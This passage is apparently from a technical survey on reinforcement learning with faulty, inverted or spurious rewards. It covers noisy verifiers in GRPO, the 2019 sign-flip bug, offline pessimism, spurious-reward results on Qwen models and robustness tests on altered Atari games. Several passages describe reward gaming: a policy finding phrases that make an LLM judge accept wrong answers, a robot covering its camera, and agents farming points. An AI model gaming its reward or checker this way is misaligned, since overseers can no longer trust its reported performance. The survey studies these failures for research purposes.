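$$\hat{R} = \frac{\tilde{R} - \rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1},$$

where $\rho_0$ is the false-positive rate and $\rho_1$ the false-negative rate. Cai and colleagues point out that this does nothing if one applies it before GRPO's third step. Suppose a group of four answers receives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives 1, 1, −1 and −1. With $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.2$, the corrected rewards are about 1.29, 1.29, −0.14 and −0.14, and the third step turns them back into 1, 1, −1 and −1. Cai and colleagues therefore skip the third step and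 use the corrected rewards directly in the update.

The second method, the forward correction, needs only the false-negative rate, $\rho_1$. It gives each accepted answer a weight of $\rho_1$ and each rejected answer a weight of $\rho_1 - 1$. With the same rates as before, these are 0.2 and −0.8. A right answer then has an average weight of $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$, and a wrong one has $0.1 \times 0.2 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = -0.7$. On average, the update therefore lowers only the probability of wrong answers, and right answers become more likely because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1.

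To estimate $\rho_1$ during training, Cai and colleagues use a small language model to recheck a random sample of rejected answers. On six maths benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 25.2% of problems before training and 41.1% after training with a rule-based checker. With the rechecks and the forward correction, it solved 43.1%. With the small language model as the only judge, it solved 29.6%. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training with that judge lowered the score from 12.6% to 8.7%.

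It is unclear why the corrections help. If the error rates are constant, the average uncorrected reward is the true reward times a positive factor, plus a constant that is the same for every answer. The average update of a basic policy-gradient method therefore already points in the right direction, and a correction can only change the update's size and variability. The gains may come from skipping GRPO's normalisation, or from weighting right and wrong answers differently.

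Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with the theory of Rad and colleagues. The artificial verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers, and it rejected 5% of right answers in ordinary formats but 45% in unusual ones, such as decimals. $J$ was 0.75 or 0.35, depending on the format, so the theory predicts that accuracy should improve in both cases. But uncorrected training lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. Sampling noise or unstable training might be responsible, but a positive $J$ evidently doesn't guarantee progress in a real training run.

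$J$ can also change during training. If the model finds a phrase that makes the judge accept wrong answers, it will produce more wrong answers containing that phrase, and the false-positive rate will rise. The errors then depend on the model's outputs, so they are no longer random.

### Errors tied to particular situations

Averaging over more samples removes random errors, but it doesn't help if the same situation always produces the same error. For example, a cleaning robot might earn a reward whenever its camera shows no dirt. If the robot covers the camera, the reported reward is high every time, so collecting more samples won't correct the error.

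The flip rate can also vary from place to place. Suppose one route earns two rewards of +1 that each flip with probability 0.4, and another earns a single +1 that never flips. The true returns are 2 and 1, but the average reported returns are 0.4 and 1. The agent learns to take the worse route even though every flip rate is below one half.

According to Wang and colleagues' summary, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) that any agent can be misled if nothing is known about how the reward is corrupted. In the camera example, the observations and reported rewards are exactly the same whether covering the camera is really the goal or a fault, so an agent that behaves well in one case must behave badly in the other. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that errors are random and follow a fixed confusion matrix.

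Formulas for random errors also offer little protection against deliberate tampering, because someone who can alter the rewards can choose which ones to alter. It makes more sense to restrict access to the rewards and to check the policy against a measure of success from a separate source.

In *Learning to Trust Experience*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) look for signs of bad rewards in the learning process itself. Their method, self-diagnosis, tracks how much the policy changes between updates, whether it keeps preferring the same action in a given state, and how much its randomness fluctuates. A clustering algorithm then sorts experiences into a stable and an unstable group. The method weights each experience's effect on the policy by the estimated probability that the experience belongs to the stable group.

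Tests of the method used PPO on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with five seeds. In the first test, a random value replaced the reward with probability 0.3. In the second, this happened only in a certain region of the robot's state space.

| Corruption | PPO | PPO with self-diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 805 | 854 |
| Only in one region | 1,054 | 1,914 |

Neither test inverts the reward. Random replacement with probability 0.3 gives an average reported reward of $0.7\,r + 0.3\,m$, where $m$ is the average of the random values. HalfCheetah's episodes all have the same length, so the added constant doesn't change the best policy. The first test therefore measures how well the agent learns from a weaker signal. The improvement of 50 points is small compared with the standard deviation of more than 100 between runs, although the worst run improved from 383 to 634.

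The second test can mislead the agent because, within the region, rewards above $m$ look lower than they are and rewards below $m$ look higher, while rewards elsewhere are accurate. The improvement in this test is large, but Zhang and colleagues give no results for undisturbed rewards, so the method may make PPO learn better with or without corruption. This is plausible because giving less weight to unstable updates could help in any task.

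Self-diagnosis also can't detect a reward that has the wrong sign throughout training, because the agent learns the opposite task as steadily as it would have learned the right one.

### The sign error of 2019

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which a programming mistake inverted the reward. The researchers were training a language model to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. People chose the best of four continuations at a time. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices and supplied the reward $r$.

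A model that maximises such a reward without restraint stops writing normal text. In a run with an artificial sentiment reward and no restraint, it produced strings of words such as "easily easily easily". Ziegler and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. If $\pi$ is the model in training and $\rho$ the original one, the total reward for a continuation $y$ of a passage $x$ is

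$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this total chooses continuations with probability proportional to $\rho(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$.

While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. They write that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The model therefore optimised for negative sentiment while staying close to natural language.

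Their account doesn't spell out how the two flips combined. The most likely explanation is that the first flip reversed the whole total, which on its own would have turned the penalty into a bonus for abnormal text. The second flip then restored the penalty, leaving only $r$ with the wrong sign. The best policy would be proportional to

$$\rho(y \mid x)\,e^{-r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The factor $\rho$ explains why the text stayed fluent. If $\beta = 0.5$ and two continuations with rewards of 1 and −1 are equally likely under the original model, the trained model is $e^4$, or about 55, times as likely to produce the worse one. But a string of gibberish that is a billion times less likely than ordinary text under the original model would need a reward more than 10 points lower to become the more likely of the two after training.

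The human raters were instructed to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative and never to choose it, even if it was cheerful. Such text therefore had the lowest reward, and flipping the sign gave it the highest. The model soon produced only such text, even when the opening passage was innocent.

The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only when training had finished, and the raters had no way to stop it. Ziegler and colleagues suggest a mechanism like the cord in Toyota's factories that lets any worker stop the production line. Monitoring the total that the algorithm maximised probably wouldn't have helped, because successful training increases that total whether or not its sign is right. Reading a few samples would have exposed the error at once.

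### When the sign changes during training

The 2019 model was trained with the wrong reward sign and then discarded. Another question is whether an agent relearns if the sign flips after it has learned the task.

Majadas, García and Fernández (2021), in *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards*, studied this in a simple setting without neural networks. An agent had to find one of several goals in a 20-by-20 grid. Each goal gave a reward of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and every other square gave 0. The agent used SARSA, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated returns much as Q-learning does. After 1,000 episodes, when the agent had learned a route, the experimenters began flipping the sign of the goal reward with a fixed probability. They averaged the results over 50 grids.

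At a flip rate of 0.3, performance dropped to its lowest point within a few episodes. Agents that took random actions in a small share of their steps then partly recovered. Agents that never took random actions failed, and so did those that used softmax, a rule that picks actions with higher estimated values more often. At flip rates above 0.4, no agent kept a working policy.

This differs from the limit of 0.5 given by the formula for random flips because the formula describes an average over many rewards, and these agents effectively averaged only about the last 15. Their learning rate was 0.125, so each new reward replaced an eighth of the old estimate. For a goal worth 1 and a flip rate of 0.3, the estimate for the final step settles around 0.4. Three flipped rewards in a row push it below 0, and at a flip rate of 0.4, two are enough. The agent then values reaching the goal less than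 staying away from it, which earns 0.

An agent that never explores can't recover from a low estimate of the goal's value, because it no longer visits the goal and so gets no rewards that could raise the estimate. Occasional random actions bring some agents back to the goal, which fits the partial recovery. With a lower learning rate, flipped rewards would drive the agent away from the goal less often, but the agent would also respond more slowly to a real change in the task.

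For the same reason, an agent may not recover after the reward's sign is corrected. In the grid, an agent that has learned to avoid the goal receives a reward of 0 at every step before and after the correction. In CartPole, every step earns a reward, so the agent receives correctly signed rewards immediately.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test with a neural network, inverting every reward for the first 30% of PPO's training on HalfCheetah and then restoring the true sign. The average weight given to experiences under self-diagnosis was low at first and rose after the change, which they interpret as recovery from the misleading rewards. But the weight also rose gradually in another of their tests, which added random noise to correct rewards, so the low early values may reflect an untrained policy that is still changing quickly rather than the inverted rewards. For the inversion test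 they report only the weight, not the return, so we can't tell how well the robot learned to run after the sign was restored.

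## Why do some agents improve on wrong or inverted rewards?

Two groups of experiments produced good results from rewards that were wrong, random or inverted. This is surprising because, by the arithmetic of random flips, an agent should learn a bad policy when most rewards have the wrong sign. One group trained agents on robot tasks using fixed datasets, and the other trained language models on mathematics problems. In both, much of the good behaviour came from a source other than the reward.

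### Learning from recordings

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. If its network overestimates the value of an action that isn't in the dataset, the agent will prefer that action, and it can't correct the estimate by trying the action out. Offline algorithms therefore use pessimism, which means they assign low values to actions that lead outside the recorded data.

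*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li et al., 2023) replaced the rewards in offline datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negatives of the true rewards. On the one-legged Hopper robot, the resulting policies often did much better than the policies that collected the data, and some beat agents trained on the true rewards.

CartPole shows how this can happen. With an inverted reward of −1 per step, an agent that learns by trial and error drops the pole. Suppose instead that the agent learns from recordings that stop when the pole falls, and that a pessimistic algorithm assigns −2 to every step without data. Dropping the pole after ten steps is then worth $-10 - 2 \times 490 = -990$, while balancing it for all 500 steps is worth −500. The agent keeps the pole up because the algorithm penalizes the steps without data. If the algorithm assigned 0 to those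 steps, dropping the pole would again be best.

Li and colleagues prove a general version. With enough pessimism, an offline algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \tilde{r}(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le 0,$$

where $\tilde{r}$ is the reported reward and $c$ is 1 for any combination of state and action missing from the data and 0 otherwise. Since $c$ is never negative, the constraint requires the agent to stay within the recorded data for good. They call this tendency a survival instinct.

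The agent still uses the reported reward to choose among the policies that stay within the data, so a wrong reward is harmless only if nearly all of those policies are good. This is often true when failures end a recording early, because the longer recordings then show better behaviour. Li and colleagues call this length bias. Data can have this bias without coming from an expert, since even a clumsy policy produces longer recordings when it happens to do well.

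Copying the recorded actions doesn't have the same effect. In a small grid world, touching lava ended a recording early, while an agent that reached a key could stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic algorithm reached the key with all three wrong rewards, but an agent that imitated the data failed. An imitator copies the first steps of good and bad recordings alike, whereas the pessimistic algorithm also accounts for where those steps lead.

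### Which datasets protect the agent

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms. Two of them, ATAC and PSPI, are provably pessimistic. The others were IQL and CQL, which are popular in practice, and the decision transformer, which predicts actions that fit a desired return. The walking and running tasks came from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. Each task had several datasets, collected using policies of different quality.

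| Datasets | Do longer recordings have higher returns? | Results with wrong rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper and Walker2d, medium quality | Yes, strongly | ATAC and PSPI generally do well |
| Hopper and Walker2d, mixed policies | Less clearly | Usually worse than with the true reward |
| HalfCheetah, except expert data | No, all last 1,000 steps | Usually no better than imitation |
| HalfCheetah, expert data | No, all last 1,000 steps | Expert level |

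The expert data protects the agent for a different reason. If a near-optimal policy generated all the data, an agent that stays close to it will act well. The mixed datasets contain many ways to survive, some of them poor, so the agent needs the reward to choose among them. More varied data can therefore make an offline agent more vulnerable to a bad reward, although researchers usually want it because it allows a better policy when the reward is right.

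The decision transformer was mostly insensitive to the reward, while CQL was fragile. Li and colleagues write that CQL failed almost completely on all the Walker2d datasets, but also that all five algorithms, including CQL, could reach expert level on the Walker2d expert data. At least one of these claims must be too strong.

The Hopper and Walker2d results are less general than they look, because the runs with wrong rewards used data from which the researchers had removed the transitions that record a fall. With those transitions included, an inverted reward would favour falling early, since a fall ends the episode and prevents further negative rewards. Without them, the data doesn't include the outcome of a fall, so a pessimistic algorithm penalises falling. An engineer who inverts the reward in an unedited dataset may get a much worse policy.

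The effect also appeared in 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, such as pushing an object to a target. Each dataset had 10 recordings from a scripted controller and 100 from the same controller with added noise. ATAC and PSPI with wrong rewards generally matched or beat imitation. Here the successful recordings were shorter, but they ended with a signal that marked the task as finished, while failed attempts timed out after 500 steps. The algorithms treated a finished task as one that could continue safely forever, so the end signals provided information about success that the replaced rewards lacked.

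To measure how much a dataset favours good behaviour, Li and colleagues take the worst true return $J_{\text{wrong}}$ among agents trained on the three wrong rewards and compare it with an estimate $J^*$ of the best possible return:

$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{J^*}{\max\{J^* - J_{\text{wrong}},\, 0\}}.$$

If the best return is 100, the estimate is 5 when the worst of the three agents earns 80 and 1.25 when it earns 20. The estimate depends on the algorithm, so a low value can mean that the algorithm wasn't pessimistic enough to benefit from the data.

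The same tendency can do harm when the recorded behaviour is bad. If a dataset contains only the decisions of a prejudiced decision-maker, a pessimistic agent will stay close to those decisions, and relabelling the data with a better reward may not change the agent's behaviour much.

### Coin tosses as rewards for mathematics

The survival instinct does not apply to a language model that writes new answers throughout training. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) still found large improvements with wrong rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same problem. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the 500 problems in their test set, MATH-500.

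| Reward | Which answers earn a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those that match the reference answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those that match a most common answer that was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Any answer, with probability 0.5 | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that contain a boxed expression | 13.8 |

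The February 2026 revision keeps the gains for correct and random rewards. The other three figures come from the first version, published in June 2025.

These gains depend heavily on the model family. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved reliably with every reward except the random one. OLMo2 models stayed roughly flat with incorrect and random rewards and improved substantially only with correct ones. Llama models gained little from wrong rewards and sometimes got worse.

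A random verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its $J$, the difference between the two acceptance rates, is 0, and the analysis by Rad and colleagues predicts no progress. The incorrect reward never accepts a right answer, so its $J$ is below 0. But their equation describes the competition between right and wrong answers to a single problem. It doesn't include habits that affect many problems at once, such as how a model writes out its solutions.

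Shao and colleagues call one such habit code reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It got 60.9% of those solutions right, compared with about 28% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to as much as 95.6%. If the two success rates had stayed the same, that shift alone would have raised the overall score to about 59%, accounting for roughly half of the 21.4-point gain.

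Direct tests support this explanation. Making the model begin each answer with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points and Qwen2.5-7B's by 19.4. Qwen2.5-7B did worse with code than without it, and in training it improved mainly by no longer using code. But code isn't the whole explanation. When the researchers gave the incorrect reward only for answers without Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained just as much on MATH-500, though less on harder tests.

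The incorrect reward can also encourage useful behavior. Shao and colleagues propose that many of the wrong labels are close to the correct answers, so the model may earn the reward through mostly sound reasoning. To match a label, the model must also present its answer in a form that the checker can read. Rewarding a specific plausible mistake therefore differs greatly from inverting the verifier, which would reward every wrong answer, including nonsense.

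### Clipping and prompts

A random reward doesn't favor code, so something else must consistently push the model toward it. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one batch of data can change the policy. Let $w$ be the new probability of a token (a word or part of a word) divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. With a clipping limit of $\epsilon = 0.2$, GRPO stops reinforcing a token once $w$ exceeds 1.2 and stops penalizing it once $w$ falls below 0.8.

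With random rewards, encouragement and discouragement cancel on average as long as $w$, the token's new probability divided by its old one, is between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2, clipping removes the encouragement, so the probability tends to fall back towards its old value. Below 0.8, clipping removes the discouragement, so the probability tends to rise back. But a token with an old probability of 0.85 can never exceed the upper limit, since that would require a probability above 1.02. Clipping can then only push its probability up, so common choices tend to become more common.

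Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give this example and contrast it with a token at 0.5, whose probability can reach both limits, 0.4 and 0.6. They argue that random updates rarely push it past either limit, so clipping has little effect on it. The same argument casts doubt on the effect at 0.85, where the probability would have to drop to 0.68 before the upward pull begins. That drop takes a larger change in the network's output than a drop from 0.5 to 0.4, so the bias may be very weak.

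Experiments haven't settled whether clipping causes these gains. Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, and the model's use of code and its accuracy did not rise over 650 steps as they had with clipping. With other random seeds, though, runs without clipping sometimes improved and sometimes got worse by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared algorithms and found that, with random rewards, RLOO and REBEL left performance flat, while PPO and GRPO could raise or lower it considerably. In a simple choice task with no language model, GRPO favoured options that were already more likely at the start, but the basic policy-gradient method did not. The choice of algorithm clearly affects the result, but PPO and GRPO don't reliably extract knowledge from random rewards, since they can also lower performance.

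Part of the 21.4 points may reflect an unfavourable prompt at the start. In a companion note, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same researchers report that adding irrelevant text to the prompt raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Wu and colleagues found that the model's official chat template, a fixed frame of text around each question, lowered its score substantially. In their replication, much of the apparent gain from training restored the score the model had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training meant to improve reasoning should at least beat a better prompt, which requires no training.

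### Had the model already seen the questions?

Wu and colleagues proposed that the test questions had leaked into Qwen's pretraining data. To check, they gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The Qwen model also answered 53.6% of these incomplete questions correctly. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, it reproduced none of the missing text and answered only 2% correctly.

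Results on two editions of AIME, a mathematics competition, fit this explanation. Shao and colleagues found that random and incorrect rewards each raised the score on the 2024 edition by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 edition, which is too recent for the models to have seen, the rewards other than the correct one changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. But each edition has only 30 questions, so 10.2 points is about three questions.

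For a cleaner test, Wu and colleagues wrote a program, RandomCalculation, that generates new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps. They trained on 700 problems and tested on another 300, using 5-step problems in one experiment and 10-step problems in another. The answers often have many decimals, so a simple right-or-wrong reward would almost never be positive. For a model's answer $a$ and a true answer $b$, they used

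$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\Big(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\Big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 99.5 instead of 100 earns about 0.75.

With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random or incorrect rewards, it stayed near its starting level or made small, unstable gains, which faded as the problems grew from 5 to 10 steps. With inverted rewards, its performance collapsed quickly. The theory of flipped rewards predicts this collapse, since a fully inverted verifier has a $J$ of −1.

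Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains come from leaked questions and not from the model's mathematical strength. The leak is well established, but the experiment doesn't rule out a role for mathematical strength. Besides being new, the RandomCalculation problems consist of long arithmetic with precise decimals, where writing Python without running it may help much less than it does on the competition problems in MATH-500. The training questions and the form of the reward also changed. A fairer comparison would use new problems like those in MATH-500.

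There is also evidence that Qwen memorised methods as well as answers. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which would make a memorised answer wrong. But the model stopped using code when they rewrote a problem with a different story. It may have been trained on many worked solutions of a certain type and learned to apply the same method when the wording was familiar.

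Later work has not settled the dispute. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to particular layers that, on its account, switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. But it treats any question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which would also include questions the model had learned to solve.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) supports the opposite view, that wrong rewards can help even without a leak. Its training questions came from datasets missing from Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, which makes a leak of those questions less likely but doesn't show that the test questions were new. Chen et al. also found that clipping under random rewards makes a model's outputs more predictable, but that this alone is not enough to improve accuracy. If so, clipping can't fully explain the improvement either.

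*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty verifiers, lists clipping, leaked questions and model strength as competing explanations and leaves the question open. In support of model strength, it cites evidence that clipping bias is too small to provide a learning signal and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. The studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models, so their results conflict less directly than they seem to. Leaked questions probably explain part of the gain on MATH-500, and prompts and habits such as code reasoning probably explain another part, but no experiment so far has measured how much each contributes.

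### Replacing the reward as a control

Li et al. and the conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* both recommend training with wrong rewards as a routine check. If an agent improves as much with a meaningless reward as with the true one, the benchmark result does not show that the true reward taught the behaviour.

Gao (2026), in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, splits the total gain into parts by comparing four versions of a model. Let $a_F$ be the accuracy of the untrained model and $a_R$, $a_M$ and $a_T$ the accuracies after training with random, majority-vote and true rewards. Then

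$$a_T - a_F = (a_R - a_F) + (a_M - a_R) + (a_T - a_M).$$

Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, 27.1 with rewards based on majority vote, and 29.1 with rewards based on the correct answers. The 2-point difference between the last two is uncertain, because the sampling error of a single score on 500 questions is about 1.8 points.

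Gao applied the formula to a simplified simulation of GRPO. When the model's most common answer was right 80% of the time, the true reward gave 12.2 points higher accuracy than random rewards, and rewarding the majority vote gave 11.6 points higher. When the most common answer was right only 35% of the time, the majority vote gave 5.3 points lower accuracy than random rewards and 34.8 points lower than the true reward. A verifier that seems essential for a weak model can therefore seem nearly worthless for a strong one. Random rewards changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points in this simulation, so it leaves out whatever caused Qwen's 21.4-point gain.

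The control works only if the replacement reward contains no information about success. In CartPole, random rewards between 0 and 1 average 0.5 per step, so an agent that learns by trial and error would balance the pole longer to collect more of them, making it look as if the reward doesn't matter. A constant reward of +1 also fails as a control there, because it is the true reward. The majority vote contains a good deal of information too when the model is usually right, which is why Shao and colleagues class it as a weak reward rather than a spurious one.

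Models can also reach similar scores for different reasons. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with wrong rewards, the share of its solutions that contained code stayed high. With correct rewards, that share rose at first, then fell as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. The correct reward apparently taught the model something that the wrong ones did not, even though the scores were similar. To find out whether the reward had an effect, researchers should therefore also compare the solutions and test on new problems.

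A large difference between the results of training with true and inverted rewards can make the true reward look more helpful than it is. Suppose an untrained model scores 50, and training raises its score to 52 with the true reward but lowers it to 10 with the inverted reward. Of the 42-point difference, 40 points come from the harm done by the inverted reward. Comparing both results with the untrained model's score prevents this mistake. In GRPO, a constant reward has the same effect as leaving the model untrained, because subtracting the group's mean reward makes every advantage zero. In offline learning, a reward of zero is a useful additional test because pessimism still shapes the policy.

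## What happens when the environment changes?

When the environment changes, an agent can fail even with accurate rewards and observations, because its old policy may no longer suit the task. A faulty reward, by contrast, misleads the agent about a task that stays the same. A frozen policy will keep working only if its existing responses also suit the new rules. An agent that is still learning can try to learn a new policy, but long training can damage its network's ability to learn.

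### Kinds of change

A sudden change, such as a broken gear, can turn a good policy into a bad one from one step to the next. A gradual change, such as a wearing tyre, does less damage at any one moment, but a learning agent never quite catches up with it. Suppose the agent keeps an estimate of some reward and, after each new observation, moves the estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards it. If the true value rises by $v$ per step, the estimate ends up trailing it by

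$$\text{lag} = \frac{v}{\alpha}.$$

With $v = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.125$, the lag is 0.08. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.5 cuts the lag to 0.02 but makes the estimate noisier. If single rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the random error of the estimate grows from about 0.26 to 0.58. A larger $\alpha$ is therefore better suited to a changing environment than to a steady one.

When conditions recur, an agent benefits from remembering what it learned the last time. For example, a delivery robot that drives on dry roads in summer and icy roads in winter should ideally keep both policies. But months of training on ice change the same parameters that held the dry-road policy, so the robot may have to relearn it every spring. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting.

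It also matters whether the dynamics or the reward function changes. If someone blocks a corridor, the robot's dynamics change. If a customer moves from door A to door B, the reward function changes, but everything the robot learned about the corridors remains true, so a learning agent can reuse much of it. A frozen policy would keep delivering to door A, since the reward isn't one of its inputs. Its true return would fall because the task has changed, whereas an inverted reward report wouldn't lower it. If the corridor is blocked instead, the frozen policy observes the obstacle and may find a way around it.

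### How far the return falls and how fast it recovers

Suppose two agents each earn a reward of 100 per episode until the environment changes. Agent A drops to 0 for 100 episodes and then returns to 100. Agent B drops to 90 and stays there. Over the 1,000 episodes after the change, both average 90.

The tie depends on the length of the experiment. Over the first 100 episodes, A averages 0 and B averages 90. Over 10,000 episodes, A averages 99 and B still averages 90. An engineer whose robot breaks when it falls would prefer B, and one who plans to run a program for years would prefer A. An experimenter has to report the lowest return after the change and the recovery time separately to tell the agents apart.

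### Atari games with small changes

A frozen policy can't recover from a change in its environment, so the only thing to measure is how far its performance drops. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* measures this drop on slightly altered Atari games. The games' source code isn't public, so the researchers built HackAtari, which alters a game by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game runs.

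In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball up and down. The researchers located the memory cell that stores the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever that value indicates that the ball is moving towards the agent, HackAtari overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its previous value, so the opponent stands still. The agent's task of hitting the ball back is unchanged.

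HackAtari offers more than 200 variations of Atari games, most of which make a game easier or change only its appearance. This is a good choice because if a variation made the game harder, a lower score might reflect only the added difficulty.

The researchers tested six deep reinforcement-learning algorithms on about 30 variations of 17 games. The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames, about 39 days of play at 60 frames per second. For 15 of the variations, they also tested 128 people, who practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and the variation for another 15. The table gives some of the scores before and after the change. The IMPALA algorithm gathers experience from many copies of a game in parallel.

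| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no dangerous monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Frostbite: ice floes aligned and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Pong: opponent stands still | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
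| Space Invaders: shields three pixels to the right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Breakout: red paddle and ball | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

The agents had trained with sticky actions, so they can't have relied on memorised button presses as the Brute did. In Pong, they probably inferred the ball's position from the opponent's paddle, which is normally level with the ball. This shortcut fails when the paddle stops moving. Earlier analyses missed the problem because maps of the pixels that influence the agent highlight the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play. IMPALA's performance fell only slightly, which shows that an agent can learn the game without depending so heavily on this cue.

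The Kangaroo result has a different cause. The player is a mother kangaroo who can climb to her joey or earn points by punching monkeys, and the researchers note that agents tend to punch monkeys rather than rescue the joey. Without the monkeys, a frozen policy that does this loses its source of points. Punches do earn points in the original game, so the agents' behaviour was consistent with the scoring. The test shows that the score rewards something other than what its designers presumably wanted, which is a fault of the reward as much as of the agent.

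Nobody knows exactly why DQN scores 0 in Freeway, a game about crossing a road. It may have learned to wait for a car to pass, and would therefore wait forever in front of a parked one. A drop in score alone doesn't show which shortcut the agent learned. The Pong test is more informative because it disables one suspected cue and leaves the ball unchanged, although the frozen paddle also produces screens that the agent has never seen.

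The colour changes are observation shifts, not concept drift, because the game works as before. Their effects vary widely. Turning all the blocks in Breakout red left DQN's and PPO's scores slightly higher than before, whereas a red paddle and ball made both agents nearly useless. In a recoloured version of River Raid, DQN scored 439 and PPO 368, well below the 1,476 points scored by random play. Showing the agent only the outlines of objects solves this problem. One such agent scored 7,948 in the original River Raid and 7,638 in the recoloured one. However, these agents still lost much of their score in most of the games where the gameplay changed.

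Some variations also change how many points are on offer, so the researchers subtract the score $R$ of a random player from the agent's score $M$ in both versions:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) - (M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}{|M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}}|}.$$

In one variation of Asterix, random play earns 2,063 points instead of 219. DQN's raw score falls by 63%, from 10,212 to 3,812. Subtracting the random-play score from each figure raises the loss to 82%, because random play would earn more than half of the remaining points.

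By this measure, people improved on 13 of the 15 variations and did worse on Ms. Pac-Man and, slightly, on Bank Heist. IMPALA, the most robust of the ordinary deep agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15. It is unclear why IMPALA did better than the others. The researchers cite its network as one reason, but they describe PPO's network inconsistently, in one place as the standard small one and in another as similar to IMPALA's.

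The size of the gap between people and agents is uncertain because they were tested under different conditions. People kept learning during their 15 minutes with the variation, while the agents' policies were frozen. People also always played the variation last, so some of their improvement may come from practice. In an example of the instruction screen for Freeway, they are even told that all the cars have stopped, which no agent was told. A fairer comparison would give the agents some time to learn the new version too, or count only each person's first few attempts. The differences in testing still don't explain why an agent that crosses a road 27 times in moving traffic can't cross it when all the cars stand still.

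### Heavier bodies and slippery floors

Robot simulators let researchers change the physics by a known amount. *RRLS*, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), varies masses and friction on six simulated robots. In the hardest setting for Ant, the four-legged robot, the torso can be up to nine times, and one front leg up to 75 times, as heavy as normal. For HalfCheetah, the floor's friction ranges from a quarter of normal to ten times normal.

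The test runs the frozen policy at every point on a grid covering these ranges and reports the average and worst returns. The physics stay constant within an episode. The policy receives only the positions and speeds of the robot's parts, so it can't directly observe how heavy the robot has become.

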